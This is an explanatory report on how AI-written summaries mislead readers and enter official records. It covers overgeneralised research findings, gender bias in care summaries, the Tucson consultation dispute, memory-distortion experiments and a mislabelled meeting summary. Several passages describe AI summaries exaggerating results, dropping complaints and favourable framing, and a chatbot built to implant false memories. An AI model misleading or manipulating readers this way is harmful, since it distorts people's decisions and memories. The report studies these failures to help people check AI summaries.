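Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies made most of them worse, and across the study it nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling somebody not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation. They tried only one wording, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with it, so another instruction might work. They suggest that developers make their tools report results in the past tense, which users could also ask for. Setting a model's temperature (the randomness of its word choices) to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%,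 but many chat windows don't offer that setting.

The researchers compared the AI summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarise new medical research for other experts. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries of the same 100 articles. This ratio overstates how much more often such conclusions appeared. If 20% of the human summaries had one, for instance (odds of 1 to 4), about 55% of the AI summaries would. The result comes from only three models (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek), and experts are a demanding comparison, because a university press officer might well overgeneralise more.

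Many of these changes would do little harm. One original stated that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a type of irregular heartbeat, and the summary changed this to "does not significantly increase", which most readers would take to mean much the same. Another original reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option", which goes well beyond that finding. The published rates count both sorts of change, so a rate of 45% doesn't mean that 45% of summaries would lead someone to a bad decision.

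The researchers tested the newest of their ten models in March 2025, and all ten are now old. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on models from 2026. Those models may not do better, since several of the newer models in this study overgeneralised more than the older ones. The coding rules need no special software, so a university library could apply them to whichever tool the university licenses.

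### How AI summaries compare with human ones

In an early government trial, now mainly of historical interest, Amazon Web Services tested AI summaries for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the country's financial services regulator, in January and February 2024. The commission was finding it too onerous to read every submission to parliamentary inquiries, according to RNZ (2024). An AI model and ten staff summarised five submissions to an inquiry into audit and consultancy firms (Asia Financial, *Humans defeat AI models in document summary test*).

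In an Australian government trial, five assessors scored summaries of submissions without knowing that AI had written some of them. *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (Information Age, 2024) reports that the human summaries scored 61 out of 75 and the AI summaries 35. The assessors found that the AI summaries missed points and included irrelevant material and some false information. They thought the tool could create extra work, partly because someone would have to check its facts and because the original submissions sometimes presented the information better. The commission's chair told senators that the AI summary was bland but not misleading, although Amazon's draft report said that some of the summaries contained misleading information.

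iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* gives some of the separate scores. The AI summaries came close to the human ones for coherence, with 10 points out of 15 against 12, but got only 5 for identifying recommendations on how to regulate conflicts of interest. They were fairly readable, then, but often missed something the regulator wanted to know. The model was Llama2-70B, which is very weak by current standards, and the testers spent only a week improving its instructions. The scores say little about what a tool would do with the same submissions today.

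*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger blind comparison of human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The material included very long documents, science news, legal texts and sets of several documents. Readers ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. On a five-point scale, the human summaries led by 0.17 to 0.51 points for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude led by 0.13 to 0.25 points for coherence. The models also followed the order of the source more closely than the human writers did and condensed it less. That could matter with a council report whose main risk appears in an appendix, because a human writer may be more willing to move it to the top.

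The comparison also depends on what counts as an error. When the researchers checked claims against outside sources, the human summaries were slightly more accurate. But when they checked the science summaries against the source texts alone, the human ones scored below the models' average, because human writers had added background from elsewhere. Such background is useful in a news story, but in a summary of what residents told a council it would be a mistake even if it were true.

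The human summaries in this test were probably better than most offices can expect, and the researchers didn't measure overgeneralisation as such. Whether AI does better than a person may depend mostly on who would otherwise write the summary and how much time they would have.

Asking a model to edit may work better than asking it to write. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 people with a background in machine learning rated research abstracts. They gave the best ratings to abstracts written by a person and edited by a model, and the worst to those a model had written from the full paper. The model was small and old, and the ratings measured readers' impressions, not accuracy.

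### Different emphasis for men and women

A change of emphasis can be impossible to spot in a single summary. The best evidence comes from social care. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took the records of 617 older people from a London local authority and made versions with the person's gender swapped. Language models then summarised the male and female versions. Because both described the same needs, a consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model. Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* reports 29,616 pairs, or 48 per person.

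Google's Gemma showed the largest differences. Its summaries of men focused more on physical and mental health and used more direct language, while its summaries of women played down their needs more often. eWeek's *Study: AI Downplays Women's Health Issues* reports that the words "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often for men, while "despite" appeared more often for women, in phrases about managing well despite an impairment. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* gives an example in which the model described an 84-year-old man as having a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility", but its summary of the same notes about a woman suggested that she was "independent" despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3, from the same generation, showed no gender differences on any measure.

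Either description might be fair, since someone can have poor mobility and still be independent. But people get social care based on how great their needs appear. In Local Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers*, Rickman warns that social workers who rely on such summaries may assess identical cases differently. The study didn't test whether they do, and it used models released in 2024. Google has since updated Gemma.

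The contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 suggests that only some models have this problem, so a council would need to test the one it uses. Someone reviewing one woman's summary probably wouldn't notice anything wrong, because they would have no summary of an otherwise identical man to compare it with. A school could adapt the swap test for summaries of pupils' support records by changing a pupil's gender or home language and comparing the results.

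### Sorting comments into themes

A tool that condenses a large set of public comments can easily lose a rare view. Some tools label each comment with a theme and count the labels. Others summarise the comments in batches and then summarise those summaries, so that they can handle more text than a model can process at once.

Summarizing comments in batches can remove a minority view completely. A proposed school merger might draw 400 comments, 12 of them from parents worried about wheelchair access. If the tool divides the comments into ten batches of 40, each batch will contain about one of the 12. A summary of each batch's main points will probably leave that comment out. The final summary, which is built from the batch summaries, would then omit the concern even though 12 parents raised it.

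The most common comments may not be the most important, even when they are counted accurately. Of 180 student comments on a university module, 60 might complain about slow marking and two might report that a tutor mocked someone's accent. A list of the five most common themes would include the complaints about marking and probably omit the reports about the tutor, which the university needs to hear about first.

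### The Tucson school closures

A dispute in Arizona in autumn 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a thematic summary is fair. Tucson Unified School District proposed closing seven schools. It hired a consultant, Bill de la Cruz, for $75,000 to advise officials and collect the community's views. Hundreds of people took part in the four sessions he led, where he presented the district's data and then asked participants about their concerns and about opportunities for the district.

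De la Cruz presented a summary to the district's governing board on 27 October. The Arizona Daily Star's *TUSD closure plans draw criticism at near-empty auditorium* lists the five key concerns he named: teaching quality, school safety and culture, transport, student support, and specialised programmes such as special education. Jennifer Eckstrom, a board member, felt that the summary contained more positive than negative feedback and asked for more of what people had actually said. Sadie Shaw, another member, agreed that she had heard people raise more concerns than the summary contained. De la Cruz replied that he was sharing what he had heard from the community, not his own opinion.

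At a later meeting, the board's clerk read out a question from a local education advocate about whether the district was using ChatGPT to decide which schools to close. Shaw answered that, according to the consultant, his company had used ChatGPT to synthesise the feedback. De la Cruz then confirmed to the Arizona Daily Star that AI had helped to find recurring topics, compare sessions and draft preliminary themes, but said that it hadn't replaced professional judgement. The board's president, Ravi Shah, considered this use appropriate given how many people had commented, and the superintendent, Gabriel Trujillo, also supported it.

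We know that the consultant used AI and that the two board members complained the summary was too positive, but it is only suspected that ChatGPT left out negative feedback. The Star's reports don't compare the summary with the full set of comments. The summary may have been positive because De la Cruz chose what to emphasise, or because the question about opportunities drew positive answers. Chatbots tend to be agreeable, as the Star points out, but that doesn't show what happened to these comments.

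The consultant's list kept some of the main topics. McKinney, in *Tucson Unified School District wraps up community meetings on potential closure*, reported for local television that families had raised class sizes, transport and safety, and two of those three appear in the list. But the list doesn't show what people feared about transport, or how many opposed closing any schools. At the October board meeting, one parent said that her son, who has cerebral palsy, had needed a walker when he started at his school and could now walk its hallways on his own. The heading "specialised programmes" would cover her comment but omit her reason for wanting that school to stay open.

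The people who disagreed about the summary also had a stake in the decision. Eckstrom and Shaw firmly oppose the closures, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *1 vote could block TUSD's school closure plan*. The Star's *TUSD could close up to 10 schools* reports that Trujillo had called the consultant a "safeguard" because hiring an outsider would keep officials from appearing to influence the process. But AZ Luminaria reports that the district also hired the consultant's firm to work on consolidating schools and to craft messaging. KGUN 9's *TUSD teachers voice uncertainty at final board meeting* dates the board's vote to 8 December 2026.

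### Checking a thematic summary

Someone in Eckstrom's position needs a way to check a summary without trusting the person who presents it. Staff can make this possible by keeping and numbering every comment before they use any tool. They can then report how many comments arrived, how many the tool processed, how many fell under each theme and how many fitted none.

Those counts should come from labelling each comment and adding up the labels with ordinary software. Asking a chatbot how many people raised a point is riskier, since unsupported numbers and lists were among the most common failures in the tests by Khairy and colleagues. The counts should also be broken down by what people wanted. A board learns much more from "Transport: 84 comments, 71 of which expressed fears of longer journeys" than from "transport". The numbers still cover only the people who responded, and 50 copies of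 a campaign letter may need a separate line.

Each theme should include several quotations and the numbers of the comments they come from. A text search will show whether a quotation is real. A person still has to read the whole comment, because "I would support the merger" means something different if the sentence continues "if the bus took less than 45 minutes".

Some school districts let the public do part of this checking. The San Francisco Unified School District's *Community feedback* page links to participants' written comments as well as the key themes of its meetings. Austin ISD's *School Consolidations Virtual Info Sessions Feedback Summary* reports more than 430 participants in three meetings and lists their concerns under a separate heading, including the fear that consolidation would disproportionately affect low-income neighbourhoods. Publishing every comment would be riskier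 for a university module with nine students, who might recognise each other's complaints, but the university could give the full set to a reviewer outside the department.

Counts and quotations test only the themes the tool found, so someone also has to look for views it missed. They can start with the comments that fitted no theme, search the full set for words such as "oppose", "unsafe" and "unfair", and ask the tool to list every comment that disagrees with the summary's main message. These searches can all miss an objection that is worded very politely or written in another language, so a random sample of comments is worth reading too.

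With a few hundred comments, the simplest check may be to read them all. At 30 seconds each, 500 comments would take a little over four hours, which isn't long for a decision about closing seven schools. Shaw attended every session in Tucson and went through her own notes after the third. She told the Star that pulling out the main points hadn't been difficult, because many comments were repeats.

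## Why readers accept a wrong summary and remember it as fact

Sadie Shaw could question the Tucson summary because she had attended every session and kept her own notes. Most people who read an AI summary have nothing like that to compare it with. They also tend to defer to automated systems, take fluent writing as a sign of accuracy and overlook what a summary leaves out. Even someone who saw the event may start to remember it as the summary describes it.

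### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence. Psychologists studied it in aviation long before today's language models. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flight task, some of them with a computerised aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid did better on the monitoring part of the task. Those with the aid missed events it did not flag, and sometimes followed its advice even though accurate instruments contradicted it.

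Someone who relies on a meeting summary may not ask about an objection because the summary leaves it out, or may wrongly start a task the summary lists, even though her manager's email suggests that nobody assigned it.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and attributed the problem largely to attention. When people have several things to do, both experts and beginners pay less attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling well. The habit is partly reasonable. If 49 summaries in 50 are fine, someone who checks them all will rarely find an error and will soon feel that checking is a waste of time.

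Studies of newer AI tools have found similar behaviour. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people relied too much on AI advice that conflicted with their own judgement and with an expert's, which left them and their partners worse off. It also cites evidence that people who see an AI summary in their search results are less likely to click on the links. As a result, fewer people see the source, where they might notice a mistake. Not clicking isn't necessarily over-reliance, though, since someone who has already found a correct answer doesn't need to click.

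### Fluent writing

People use ease of reading as a clue to truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. Participants were more likely to judge a statement true when its colour made it easy to read.

Poor writing in a person's notes can warn readers that something is wrong. A secretary who lost track of the discussion may leave a half-finished sentence or a question mark, so a colleague reading the notes will know to ask. When a language model makes a mistake in fluent prose, readers get no such warning. Uwe Peters, who co-wrote the study of overgeneralised research findings, says in Inside Higher Ed's *AI Research Summaries “Exaggerate Findings,” Study Warns* (2025) that even subtle changes could mislead people, especially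 when the text looks polished and trustworthy.

Peters and Chin-Yee analysed the summaries but didn't test how readers reacted to them. To test the effect of fluency directly, researchers could put the same error in a smooth summary and a clumsy one, then count how many people notice it in each. The evidence here makes fluency a plausible part of the explanation, but doesn't show how large a part.

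### Missing content

A reader can at least ask whether a statement in a summary is plausible, but nothing on the page prompts her to ask what the summary leaves out.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego compared how 70 people responded to product reviews and to AI summaries of them. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* describes a headlamp whose summary kept the praise but dropped complaints about a stiff headband and an awkward charging port. People said they would buy a product 84% of the time after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original review. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* calls this a 32% increase, but it is an increase of 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms. The summaries also framed the products more positively, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the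 missing complaints.

A summary that leaves out disagreement can also mislead people. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries of social media discussions led people to see polarised threads as balanced. When the researchers displayed the percentage of commenters who agreed, people conformed more to the majority view. So although publishing counts beside the themes of a public consultation shows how many people objected, it may also make a rare objection easier to dismiss.

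For *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), Sim, Eiger and Kohno had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarise two 25-second animations made with the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. In both, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls and gets up. One junction has a stop sign and the other has a yield ("give way") sign. Each model summarised each clip five times, with instructions to be factual and neutral and to write at least 300 words. Of the 20 summaries, 19 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

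On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the 19 central details the researchers had listed. Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů* reports almost no difference between the two models on this measure. Twelve of the 20 summaries also included something invented, such as extra vehicles or reckless driving, and 13 got a critical detail wrong, including all ten of Gemini's. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) mentions one summary in which the pedestrian shifted position slightly but never entered the road.

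Someone who read a tidy 300-word description of a red car at a junction would have no particular reason to suspect a collision. Two short animations and one set of instructions can't establish a general error rate for AI summaries, and a model that summarises a meeting usually works from words rather than moving pictures.

### How a wrong summary affects memory

Sim and colleagues then tested what happens when people see an event and later read a wrong summary of it. They adapted a method from the 1970s. In experiments that Loftus, Miller and Burns reported in 1978, a total of 1,242 people watched slides of an accident at a junction. Those who later received false information about a road sign did worse on memory tests. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect.

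In the new experiment, participants recruited online watched one of the two clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a 21-sentence summary, one sentence at a time. Half read a version with the correct sign and half a version with the other sign. They then answered 12 two-choice questions. According to Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories*, the researchers asked them to answer from their memory of the video, not from the summary. The analysis included 328 people. Among those who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. They remembered at least one other detail well, with 96.6% correctly answering whether it was day or night.

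The researchers introduced the error about the sign themselves, editing AI-written text to swap one sign for the other so that they knew exactly which detail was wrong. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a plausible error once it is in a summary. It doesn't estimate how often AI makes such an error, or what people would remember after reading a summary that omitted the collision. The researchers plan to study summaries of real police videos next, according to Techno-Science.

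TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* concludes that more than half of the people ended up with an implanted false memory. But some of those who gave a wrong answer would have been wrong anyway. A simple model gives a better estimate. Suppose that a share *r* of participants answer with whatever sign the summary mentioned. Everyone else answers as if they hadn't read the summary, and a share *a* of them are right. Then

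After an accurate summary: *r* + (1 − *r*) × *a* = 0.836

After a misleading summary: (1 − *r*) × *a* = 0.448

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *r* = 0.388. On this model, about 39% of participants answered with the sign in the summary, and the others were right about 73% of the time. The model is crude, but it implies that the accurate summaries probably helped some people who had forgotten the sign. Since everyone read either an accurate or a misleading summary, the results can't show directly how much of the gap was help and how much was harm.

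Psychologists also disagree about whether results like these show that a memory has changed. McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985), in *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Event Objects*, argued that some people never noticed the original detail, while others remember both versions and trust the later one. When they removed the false detail from the possible answers in their experiments, people who had read it did about as well as people who hadn't. In a version of that test for the car clip, someone who saw a stop sign and read about a yield sign would choose between a stop sign and, say, a no-entry sign. Sim and colleagues offered the false sign as an answer, so their result doesn't settle whether the memory changed. The difference may not matter much to an institution, because the witness reports the wrong sign in both cases.

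A misleading conversation may distort memory more than a misleading summary. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article and then divided them into five groups. One group did nothing further, two read an honest or a misleading summary, and two discussed the article with an honest or a misleading chatbot. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot produced significantly more of them. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, adds that the misleading chatbot also left people with fewer correct memories. This could matter for meeting assistants that answer questions about what people said, although the chatbot in this study was designed to mislead.

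### Labels and other safeguards

Many institutions ask staff to label AI-written text, but a label may do little to protect a reader's memory. Sim and colleagues gave all participants text produced with ChatGPT, but told some that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Among those who read the misleading version, 46.3% with the AI label chose the right sign, compared with 43.4% with the human label, and the difference wasn't significant. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 80 people, which gives the difference a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way. A label might therefore help somewhat, but it probably wouldn't remove most of a 39-point gap.

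A general suspicion of AI may not help. TecnoAndroid reports that neither trust in AI nor regular use of chatbots was linked to how well participants did. A reader who sees an AI label knows the summary may contain a mistake, but not which sentence to doubt, and the label gives her nothing to check it against.

Clubic's *L’IA vous fait croire à des événements qui n’ont jamais existé* compares this result with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, under which people who oversee high-risk AI systems should know about automation bias. Clubic argues that the participants knew they might believe AI too readily and that the summary altered their memories anyway. That goes further than the evidence, because believing that AI wrote the text, as some participants did, isn't the same as knowing about a particular weakness in one's own judgement.

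In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had better results with safeguards that required more of the reader. Their 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained misinformation, then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident. The misinformation made participants' memories less accurate and influenced how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

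The researchers tested two safeguards, actively looking for errors and watching footage from a body-worn camera, and found them "largely effective" at reducing these effects. Both go further than a label, because a reader looking for errors has to compare each statement with what she remembers, and with the footage she can check the source. Since the participants had only read about the incident at first, the safeguards might work differently for an officer who had been there.

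### Influence that readers don't notice

People can be poor judges of what has influenced them. Wang and colleagues asked 278 people in the United States to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog lead, a baby's changing table and some bin bags. Participants rated each product after seeing the seller's description, again after seeing either an AI summary or customers' reviews, and a third time after seeing the other. The researchers took real summaries from Amazon and reversed the tone of some, so that a camera's "fast" autofocus became "slow".

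People's opinions generally moved toward the AI summary, and negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. Reading order mattered most. A summary had more influence when people read it before the reviews, while the reviews had a similar influence in either order. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

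This experiment concerned shopping, and staff probably have firmer views about their own department than about a dog lead. But the effect of order suggests that reading the source after a summary can correct some of the summary's influence, and that reading the source first may be even safer.

Summaries can also influence opinions on public questions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results about debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and the others had one that emphasised either benefits or harms. People's attitudes moved towards the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the shift was somewhat larger when the summary was at the top of the page. The summaries had smaller effects on what people intended to do and which policies they supported, and these effects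 weren't statistically significant for summaries that emphasised benefits. In several comparisons, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade.

People who saw a summary had more information than the control group, so a change in their opinion wasn't necessarily a mistake. But a council that puts a one-sided AI summary at the front of a consultation report could influence its members before they reach the residents' comments.

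People may later forget where an idea came from. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people produce and develop ideas, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, people were less likely to remember correctly whether they had created an idea or text with AI if AI had been involved. Reading a summary is a different task from writing with a chatbot, but staff might similarly forget whether they heard something in a meeting or read it in the notes.

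### What people learn from a summary

People can learn facts well from an accurate AI summary. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, ran two online experiments in spring 2024. In the first, 193 people read about 500 words on the Seattle General Strike of 1919, written either by ChatGPT or by experts for a blog, and then answered factual questions. Those who read the ChatGPT summary got more of them right.

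The second experiment, with about 1,900 people, compared AI summaries with Wikipedia articles and added another event, the student protests of the Third World Liberation Front. Readers of the AI summaries again scored higher, whether or not they knew that AI had written the text, and even when the researchers had given it a political slant. People with different levels of education, income and digital literacy all benefited.

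But the first experiment gave the AI summary an advantage. The researchers had ChatGPT write five questions from the blog post. In a separate session, they gave it the questions and answers and told it to include that information in its summary. Both texts contained the answers, but ChatGPT had written its summary around them. The researchers did this to reduce the risk of fabrication and to compare texts with the same basic facts. The experiment therefore tested how well people learn from a clear summary that contains what they need, not whether ChatGPT would have chosen the right facts without help.

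According to Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources*, Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments in which more than 10,000 people learned about subjects such as gardening, health and scams from either a chatbot or an ordinary web search. Chatbot users learned faster but offered fewer concrete facts afterwards. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, adds that chatbot users felt less invested in the advice they then wrote, which was sparser and less original. Other people rated this advice as less informative and less trustworthy. Some groups saw the same facts, so differences in what people read can't easily explain the whole result.

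These findings are compatible because the researchers set different tasks and measured different things. Karell and colleagues gave each person a finished text to read, then tested them on specific facts. Melumad and Yun compared reading a finished answer with searching for information, then looked at what people could write in their own words. Searching makes people decide what matters and fit the pieces together, which takes longer but probably leaves them with more to say.

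A clear summary may be better than ten pages of minutes for a school governor who only needs to know when the board approved a new uniform. If she has to explain the decision to angry parents, she would probably do better to read the board's papers. Neither study compared an AI summary with having no account at all, which may be the alternative for someone who missed a meeting.

### After attending a meeting

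None of these experiments involved a meeting, so applying their results to meetings is an inference. Suppose a chair says a deadline could move to May if the exams office agrees, and the AI summary states that the deadline has moved to May. Some people who heard the chair may read the summary a day later and remember that the move was agreed unconditionally.

Readers seem most likely to accept and remember errors in details that nobody had much reason to memorise, such as a date, a condition or who made a suggestion. Someone whose job depends on a decision will probably remember it well enough to object if a summary gets it wrong. People at work can also take notes and ask colleagues, which should give them some protection.

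The timing probably matters too. In experiments that Loftus and colleagues reported in 1978, false information had a larger effect when people received it just before the memory test than when they received it straight after the event. Many summaries arrive within minutes of a meeting, while memories are still fresh, so the greater risk may come a month later, when people reread the summary just before they approve it as the minutes.

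If twelve attendees approve the same AI summary of a meeting, their approvals are not independent checks. They may agree that the deadline moved partly because they all read that it did. As a simple precaution, one or two of them can write down the decisions and tasks from memory before opening the summary, then compare the two. Where the lists differ, they can check the recording.

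## How an unchecked summary enters official records and decisions

An unchecked AI summary usually becomes an institution's official account because people copy it, and rarely because the institution decides it should. For example, a chair might say that a deadline could move to May if the exams office agrees, and the AI summary lists the move as settled. An administrator pastes that line into the department's action log. A month later, a colleague uses the log to write a report for the faculty, which states that the department "agreed in March" to move the deadline. The exams office reads the report and starts rearranging its timetable, even though the move was supposed to depend on its agreement.

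By the time the sentence reaches the report, it has lost most of the signs that might have made someone check it. The "AI-generated" note stayed at the top of the original summary, and the report gives a month for the decision, which makes it look well documented. Anyone who checks the report against the log will find the same decision there, but both entries come from the same line of the summary.

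A summary that passes through more people isn't necessarily more likely to be checked. Suppose four people handle a summary of a recording, and each has a 20% chance of opening the recording. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them opens it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If the last three don't open it because they assume the first did, the chance falls to 20%.

### A building in the wrong Galena

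In February 2026, an error from a website reached a school board in Alaska during a funding dispute. Alaska lets students enrol in any district's correspondence programme, a form of publicly funded home schooling, and the state pays the district that runs it. The Matanuska-Susitna (Mat-Su) district expected a $23 million shortfall for the next school year. Alaska Public Media's *Mat-Su superintendent cites incorrect data in homeschool funding presentation after AI use* reports that about 2,600 students who lived in Mat-Su were enrolled in the programme run by Galena, a city of about 500 people. At about $7,000 each, they brought Galena roughly $18 million.

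Mat-Su's superintendent, Randy Trani, wanted the state to reconsider these rules. He told his board that Galena could spend the money on its own priorities while Mat-Su faced cuts. His example was a new $31 million building, which actually belonged to a different Galena, in Illinois.

Citizen Portal, a website that automatically summarises and transcribes videos of local meetings across the United States, summarised an August meeting of the Galena Unit School District in Illinois. According to Trani, its software wrongly tagged the summary as coming from the Galena City School District in Alaska. Trani then presented the building from that summary to his board. He described it as a building for the roughly 185 high school students who board in Galena, Alaska, adding an Alaskan detail to the Illinois figure.

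Galena's superintendent, Jason Johnson, objected the following Monday morning in a letter to families in the correspondence programme. That evening, Trani expressed regret in a statement and explained the wrong label. He said he had corrected the error on his district's website and contacted Galena's leaders and other elected officials, and he promised to correct it publicly at the next board meeting.

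The summary may have been a fair account of the Illinois meeting, so comparing it with the video sentence by sentence might have turned up nothing invented. The useful check was to ask which district was meeting. The video would probably have made that clear quickly, and an email to Johnson would have worked too.

Citizen Portal's website discloses its use of AI and advises people to watch the full video "for complete details and context." Trani told the board, both aloud and on his slides, that his information came from AI. The year before, the Mat-Su Sentinel, a local news outlet, had reviewed Citizen Portal's summaries, found regular inaccuracies, and concluded that they were unsuitable for news reporting. Trani didn't respond when asked whether or how he checks such material. A board member who noticed his disclosure had little chance of tracing the figure to Illinois during a 15-minute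 presentation.

Johnson's letter also listed several errors that had no known connection with AI.

| Claim in the presentation | Johnson's correction | Apparent origin |
|---|---|---|
| Galena is spending $31 million on a new building | The figure comes from Illinois | AI summary with the wrong label |
| Galena plans a series of construction projects at its residential school | It finished them between 2011 and 2019, and grants paid for all but one | Unknown |
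| State money for students outside Galena paid for a swimming pool | Galena built the pool about 25 years ago | An unnamed lawmaker, according to Trani |
| Photos show Galena's travelling water polo team | They show a volleyball team, and swimmers playing a game of water polo | Galena's social media pages, misread |

A ban on AI summaries would have kept the building out of the presentation, but not the water polo team. A call to Galena could have caught all four errors. The pool is the least clear-cut of the four. Galena built it a few years after the correspondence programme opened in 1997, so its age alone doesn't show who paid for it. Trani's statement addressed only the building.

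His main argument doesn't depend on the building, because the enrolment figures came from state data. But the building made it more vivid by suggesting that a tiny city was spending other districts' money on itself. Trani said he wasn't blaming Galena, but Johnson still feared that the false statements would become "persistent, divisive dialogue". People who heard the presentation may well remember an expensive building and forget the correction.

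### What a committee does when it approves minutes

A claim in a presentation belongs to one official, but minutes are the account that a committee adopts as its own. The committee hasn't agreed to a transcript or an AI summary of the same meeting. Najder and Loring (2026), in *Jones Walker on Proper Use of AI Note-Taking Tools*, argue that an AI output becomes minutes only after a person has carefully edited it and the board has adopted it. They compare calling it "minutes" before then to calling a rough draft a contract, which doesn't make the draft binding.

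Usually a secretary drafts the minutes and sends them out before the next meeting. Members can propose corrections before the committee accepts the text. This gives everyone who attended a set time to object, and it turns one person's notes into the group's own statement of what it decided. For councils in England and Wales, the Local Government Act 1972 requires the person presiding to sign the minutes at the same meeting or the next suitable one, and courts then accept the signed minutes as evidence without further proof.

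The Act doesn't require anyone to compare the minutes with a recording. If councillors approve an AI draft that has lost the "not" from "did not approve", those minutes have the same standing as minutes a clerk wrote carefully. Approval is a good safeguard when members read the draft closely, but when they don't, it makes errors harder to correct, because anyone who later finds one has to dispute a signed record.

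Minutes also leave out details that AI summaries tend to include. Suppose a university committee argues for half an hour about fees. The minutes might read: "The committee approved the increase for 2027, subject to a review of hardship funds." An AI summary might add that Dr Evans thought poorer students would leave and that the finance director suggested selling the library. The second detail would mislead readers if the finance director was joking. The lawyers Najder and Loring also warn that attaching views to named directors can discourage open debate, which is why well-prepared minutes typically don't name them.

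Najder and Loring still think AI is useful for first drafts of minutes from uncontroversial meetings, and for small charities that would otherwise keep poor records or none. They advise against using it for confidential sessions, allegations of misconduct and heated debates.

Their article covers companies and nonprofit organisations, and they worry partly that an opponent in court will quote a damaging remark. That is a sensible worry for a company's lawyer. A public school board has other obligations, and residents may have good reason to want to know which member opposed closing their school. A full, accurate record could serve residents better than a short one that protects the board.

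### Two accounts of the same meeting

If a committee keeps minutes while somebody's AI tool produces a summary, the meeting has two written accounts. Proskauer's *Seven Questions for Legal and Compliance Before Adopting AI Transcription Services* warns that a separate AI transcription could undermine an attempt to rely on the minutes as the best evidence of what happened. Najder and Loring are particularly concerned about absent directors who send their own notetakers. The organisation may not know that the second account exists, and the director can't correct it because they weren't there.

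The minutes of a meeting and an AI summary of it may differ without either being wrong. Suppose a university panel rejects a student's appeal. The minutes record that the panel considered her medical evidence, but the AI summary describes only the discussion of her attendance. If she obtains the summary, she may reasonably argue that the panel ignored the evidence. The software may have left out a brief discussion of it, or the secretary may have written a standard sentence about a discussion that never took place.

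When two accounts of a meeting differ, a committee can settle which one staff should follow by declaring its minutes the official record. To find out whether the committee discussed the evidence, someone would still have to listen to the recording, if it still exists, or ask the members separately what they remember before showing them either account.

### Who can ask to see a summary

An unofficial summary may still be a record that an institution has to disclose. In England, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives people a right to request information recorded in any form that a public authority holds. It also covers information that somebody else holds on the authority's behalf, so a summary on a supplier's server can count. The authority may be able to withhold parts of the summary under an exemption, such as the one for personal data, but calling it a draft doesn't take it outside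 the Act. American states have their own public records laws, with different definitions and exemptions.

In American schools that receive federal funds, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets parents inspect their child's education records, which are records directly related to the student and maintained by the school or someone acting for it. The law exempts notes that their author keeps privately as a memory aid and shows to nobody except a temporary substitute. This exemption could cover a teacher's handwritten reminder, but almost certainly not a summary that software has emailed to six colleagues. If the school keeps that summary in the student's file, the parents can ask to see it.

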